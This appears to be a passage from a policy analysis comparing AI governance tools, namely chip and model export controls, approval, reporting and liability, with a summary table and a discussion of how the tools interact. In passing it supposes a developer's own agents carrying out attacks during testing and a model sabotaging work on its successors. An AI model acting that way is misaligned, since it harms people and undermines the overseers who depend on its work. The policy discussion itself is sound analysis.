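Chip controls would not reduce this $2 billion if the developer is American, but they could reduce the risk from a similar foreign model. Suppose a Chinese developer is about to publish an equally dangerous open-weight model, and a shortage of chips delays it for six months. If defenders use that time to repair enough systems to halve the damage, the controls avert $1 billion without anyone testing either model. If defenders do nothing, the delay only postpones the damage.

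Most of the evidence for chip controls is about the spread of chips, so the amount of harm the controls have prevented has to be inferred. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that the controls have been "mostly successful" in limiting the spread of the most advanced chips, despite evasion through third countries.

Limiting access by nationality would reduce only the risk from foreign users. If they account for half of the $2 billion and the limits keep out 80% of the dangerous ones, the limits avert $0.8 billion. They also shut out foreign hospitals and banks that would have used the model to repair their own systems. The benefit disappears if the attackers can borrow an American account or switch to an equally capable open model. Misuse by Americans and attacks by the developer's own agents during testing would continue.

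Reporting averts harm only if three things happen in turn. Suppose half of the dangerous models cause a smaller incident first, developers notice and report 60% of those incidents, and officials act in time on half of the reports. Reporting then prevents 15% of the disasters (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5) and averts $0.3 billion in harm. If any step fails completely, reporting averts nothing. The second step failed in California after the attack on Hugging Face.

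These examples show that each instrument addresses a different part of the risk, but the shares in them are guesses, so the amounts can't be used to rank the instruments. The table sets out the differences. It lists approval and the EU's powers separately because they give officials much more authority than a voluntary review does.

| Instrument | When it acts | What the government learns | What it can compel | Whom it reaches | Where it fails |
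|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | Mostly just before release | Results of its own tests | Nothing | Developers that agree to take part | Missed dangers; findings that developers ignore |
| Approval | Before release | Test results and any documents the law demands | Fixes, or no release | Developers covered by the law | Missed dangers; long delays; political favouritism |
| EU powers over models | Mostly after launch | Documents, and access to the model on demand | Fixes, restrictions or recall | Developers that offer models in the EU | Harm before officials act; published weights |
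| Export controls on chips | Before training | Who is buying which chips | A licence for each controlled sale | Foreign developers that need American technology | Smuggling; Chinese-made chips; danger from American models |
| Export controls on models | Before or after release | Little, unless it also tests the model | A licence for foreign access | Foreign users of American models | Misuse by Americans; published weights; doubtful legal basis |
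| Mandatory reporting | At set dates and after incidents | What developers notice and disclose | Reports, backed by fines | Mainly the largest developers | Incidents that nobody notices or reports; reports that nobody acts on |
| Liability | After harm, with some effect beforehand | Evidence that emerges in court | Damages, and sometimes a court order | Developers that a court can reach and that can pay | Harm that nobody can trace; losses larger than the developer's assets |

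### Combinations that help

Test results can make export decisions more precise. The June order against Anthropic may be an early example. The head of BIS says the order was based on a government evaluation, but outsiders cannot tell how much the tests influenced it. If BIS linked a restriction to a published level of ability, a developer would know what it had to fix to get the restriction lifted.

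CAISI's tests of Chinese models could also help BIS decide on chip licences, because they show how far Chinese developers are behind American ones. If the gap kept shrinking under strict controls, BIS would have a reason to look for smuggling, rented computing power or distillation.

A more distant possibility is a licence built into the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes licences that expire after a set time, so that withholding renewal would switch the chip off remotely. A government could make renewal depend on safety tests, and the rule could cover American data centres as well as foreign ones. The technology still needs research, and whoever controlled the renewals would have great power over the industry.

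Testers can use reports to decide what to test. For example, if a quarterly summary showed that a model was helping to build its successors, CAISI could test whether the model would sabotage that work. No case of a report leading to a federal test appears to be public.

Liability can encourage testing if legislators design it for that purpose. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a lawsuit should pay extra damages if it did not hire competent, independent evaluators, or failed to discover and disclose the harm. After a catastrophe, its directors could also be personally liable. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) would instead reduce the liability of developers that document their safety work thoroughly. The reduction may persuade more companies to cooperate, but victims would bear part of the cost. Extra damages would leave victims' compensation intact, though Ramakrishnan doubts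 they could fully overcome a company's reasons for not looking for harms.

### Combinations that do harm

Those reasons come partly from liability, because a claimant can use a company's own test results against it. Ramakrishnan points to makers of toxic substances, which faced the same incentive not to test. He thinks this incentive is more worrying in AI, because society relies on developers to discover dangers that nobody yet understands. Strict liability would help only a little, since evidence that a company knew of the danger would still increase the damages it pays.

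It is unclear whether developers now disclose less because of lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic both published damaging findings about their models in October 2026, when many lawsuits were already under way. They might have published more without the lawsuits, but nobody outside the companies can measure what they left out.

Fear of a ban probably makes developers more willing to submit models and wait, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, but it may also make them less open about weaknesses. After what happened to Fable 5, another company's partners might report a jailbreak only to the developer, which might then fix it without telling anyone. This is an inference from the incentives, since a successfully hidden flaw leaves no public evidence.

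Ramakrishnan also warns that a developer that expects to lose a ruinous lawsuit may rush out a risky model in the hope of earning enough to survive, because it has little left to lose. He takes this argument from corporate finance, where economists call this behavior gambling for resurrection. A regulator that can stop a release would be most useful at that point, because the threat of further damages no longer has much effect.

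Restrictions on foreigners can directly reduce testing, as when UK AISI did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1. They can also keep a developer's foreign staff from repairing its safeguards. An exemption for trusted testers and for staff who fix security problems would avoid most of this damage.
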